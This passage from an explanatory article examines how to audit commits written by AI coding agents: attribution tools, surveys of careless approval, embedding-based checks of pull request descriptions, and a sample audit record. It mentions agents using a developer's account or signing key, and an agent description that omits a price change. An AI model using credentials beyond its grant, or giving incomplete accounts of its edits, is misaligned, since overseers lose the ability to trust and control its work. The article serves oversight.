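This is more reliable than guessing from the style of the code, but it depends on the hooks. Git AI's *Changelog* reports that Copilot, Codex and Cursor introduced new names for their editing tools, which "silently left AI edits untracked" until an update to Git AI. Git AI also loses track of files when a developer uses Git's rename command. Since Git stores notes separately from commits, someone can alter a note without changing the commit's fingerprint.

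agentdiff's *Know What Every AI Agent Wrote* describes a similar tool that can also sign its records. Each record contains the agent, the model, the line ranges and roughly the first 100 characters of the prompt. If the developer has set up a key, agentdiff adds a digital signature, which lets others check that the record hasn't changed since someone with that key signed it.

A signature can't show that the record was true when it was signed. The agent can supply some of the record's contents, including its own intent and a "trust" score. The private key is a file on the developer's computer, so an agent running under the developer's login could probably use it, much as Bashi AI's sessions used Manji's account.

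Another problem is that agentdiff labels a file "human" if it has no evidence of an agent session, according to the tool's *Project Context for Claude*, a file of guidance for agents working on it. If a hook breaks, agentdiff could therefore label an agent's work "human". Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft format for recording where code came from, has an "unknown" label for code whose origin nobody can determine.

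Both tools attribute code by whole lines. In the discount function, the new variable name and the new number are both on the line `discounted = price * 0.8`. If a person renamed the variable and an agent changed the number, line-level attribution couldn't show who made which change. An edit script separates the two updates but doesn't record who made them.

Recording why a change was made is harder than recording who made it, because a short prompt such as "Go with the first option" means little without the earlier conversation. *Tracybot* (Albu, Araújo Veras Rosa and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that stores the planning prompts and the agent's replies along with the final request. In a survey, 21 of 24 participants found this a clear way to represent the developer's intent, though they had seen only screenshots.

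Tracybot still credits code to the agent after a person edits it, provided the old and new text are similar enough. This is sensible for formatting changes, but if a person changed one number in a long block, Tracybot would probably credit the agent with the new value.

Git AI, agentdiff and Tracybot all help to establish where code came from. None of them is designed to record who accepted it.

### What developers approve without close review

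Even a person's approval doesn't show how much that person checked. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. They asked how often people approved, without close review, seven types of agent action, such as running destructive commands or reading sensitive files.

Of the 203, 130 (64%) often approved at least one type this way. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. Only 20% of respondents reported logging or auditing what their agents did.

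People who read the agent's code carefully weren't clearly more careful about approving its actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who inspected diffs were stricter about four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings.

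Half of the survey respondents agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. An audit record should therefore include what the approver looked at as well as the approver's name. The responses are self-reports from volunteers, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing careless, duplicate and suspected fake ones. Approving a familiar, low-risk action quickly can also be reasonable.

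### Comparing the description with the diff

Reviewers seem to notice some bad descriptions. In the study by Gong and colleagues, projects accepted 28.3% of the pull requests flagged as clearly mismatched, compared with 80.0% of the others. But the projects still merged 115 flagged pull requests.

Researchers often compare descriptions with code by using embeddings, the lists of numbers that models such as CodeBERT compute from a text. The usual score is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

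```
similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)
```

The score is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* reports a median of 0.94 for agents' pull requests and 0.93 for humans', using CodeBERT. The study gives no scores for descriptions paired with the wrong diffs, so it is unclear how close a match 0.94 indicates. CodeBERT barely distinguished vulnerable functions from their repaired versions.

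A simple calculation shows why an omission can be hard to detect. Suppose a diff contains 20 unrelated changes of equal weight, and the description covers 19 of them perfectly:

```
similarity = 19 / √(20 × 19) = 0.97
```

The incomplete description scores above the study's median. Real embeddings are less tidy than this, but they also compress a whole text into one list, where a single number has little weight.

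Gong and colleagues tested whether an embedding model could detect mismatched descriptions. It flagged 60% of all pull requests, and only about one in twelve of its flags on the hand-labelled sample was correct.

*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* compares commit messages and pull request descriptions with other text instead. For single commits, one model writes a message from the diff, and another measures how closely the original message resembles it. Agents scored 0.72 and humans 0.68. However, if the generated message omits a change, an agent isn't penalised for omitting it too. For whole pull requests, the study compares the description with the commit messages. Agents scored 0.86 and humans 0.88, but an agent that left a change out of both could still score well.

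Testing for completeness instead means checking that every change in the diff has a matching statement in the description. An edit script conveniently lists those changes. If an agent describes its edit to the discount function as "Use clearer variable names", the description explains two of the three updates but not the change from `0.9` to `0.8`. None of these studies tested such a check, and someone would still have to judge whether a vague phrase like "update pricing" covers the new number.

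### A combined record for one commit

A record of that commit could combine the edit script with the evidence about people. The values here are invented, and the hashes are shortened:

```yaml
versions:
  old: 4be1c07
  new: 9d52fa3
edit_script:
  tool: GumTree 4.0.0, original matcher
  parser: tree-sitter, Python grammar 0.23.6
  thresholds: minHeight 2, minDice 0.5, maxSize 1000
  pricing.py:
    - update name x to discounted
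    - update number 0.9 to 0.8
    - update name x to discounted
files_not_parsed:
  banner.txt: no parser, line diff saved
author:
  account: pricing-agent
  agent: Claude Code, session 7c1
  model: Claude Opus 5.5
  request: Raise the sale discount to 20% and use clearer names
  description: Use clearer variable names
approval:
  version: 9d52fa3
  decided_by: Engineer A
  confirmed_with: security key, 14:11
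  read: edit script and line diffs
tests:
  version: 9d52fa3
  command: pytest tests/test_pricing.py
  result: 14 passed at 14:02
merged: 14:20
```

The edit script shows a new price that the description omits, and the request shows that someone asked for it. Without the request, an auditor would have to investigate an unexplained price change. The tests can pass on both versions if they check only that the sale price is lower than the full price, so the record needs to identify which tests ran.

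Approval requires a person to touch a small device called a security key. Manji argues that a decision record counts only if it comes through a channel the agent can't use.

An auditor can work out some of these fields years later, but others disappear unless someone saves them at the time:

| Field | Can an auditor recover it later? |
|---|---|
| Both versions | Yes, if the project keeps both commits. Merging a branch as one new commit creates a new hash, so the record should also keep the approved one. |
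| Edit script and list of unparsed files | Yes, from the two versions and the same tool, parser and settings. |
| Tool, parser and thresholds | No, and different thresholds can produce a different script. |
| Approving account, version and time | Yes, while the platform keeps its data. |
| Test results | Partly. An auditor can rerun the tests, but the outcome may depend on the date or on outside services. |
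| Agent, model and session | Usually not, unless a hook or a log captured them. |
| Request and conversation | Only until someone, or the agent's software, deletes them. |
| Who decided, and what that person read | No. |

A log of the agent's commands and a history of the approval settings belong with this record, because neither can be worked out from the code.

Cursor's *Agent Trace* could hold part of the record. It has fields for the version, tool, model, line ranges and a link to the conversation, but none for an approver or tests. A team could add the edit script, test results and approval in its free-form section for extra data.
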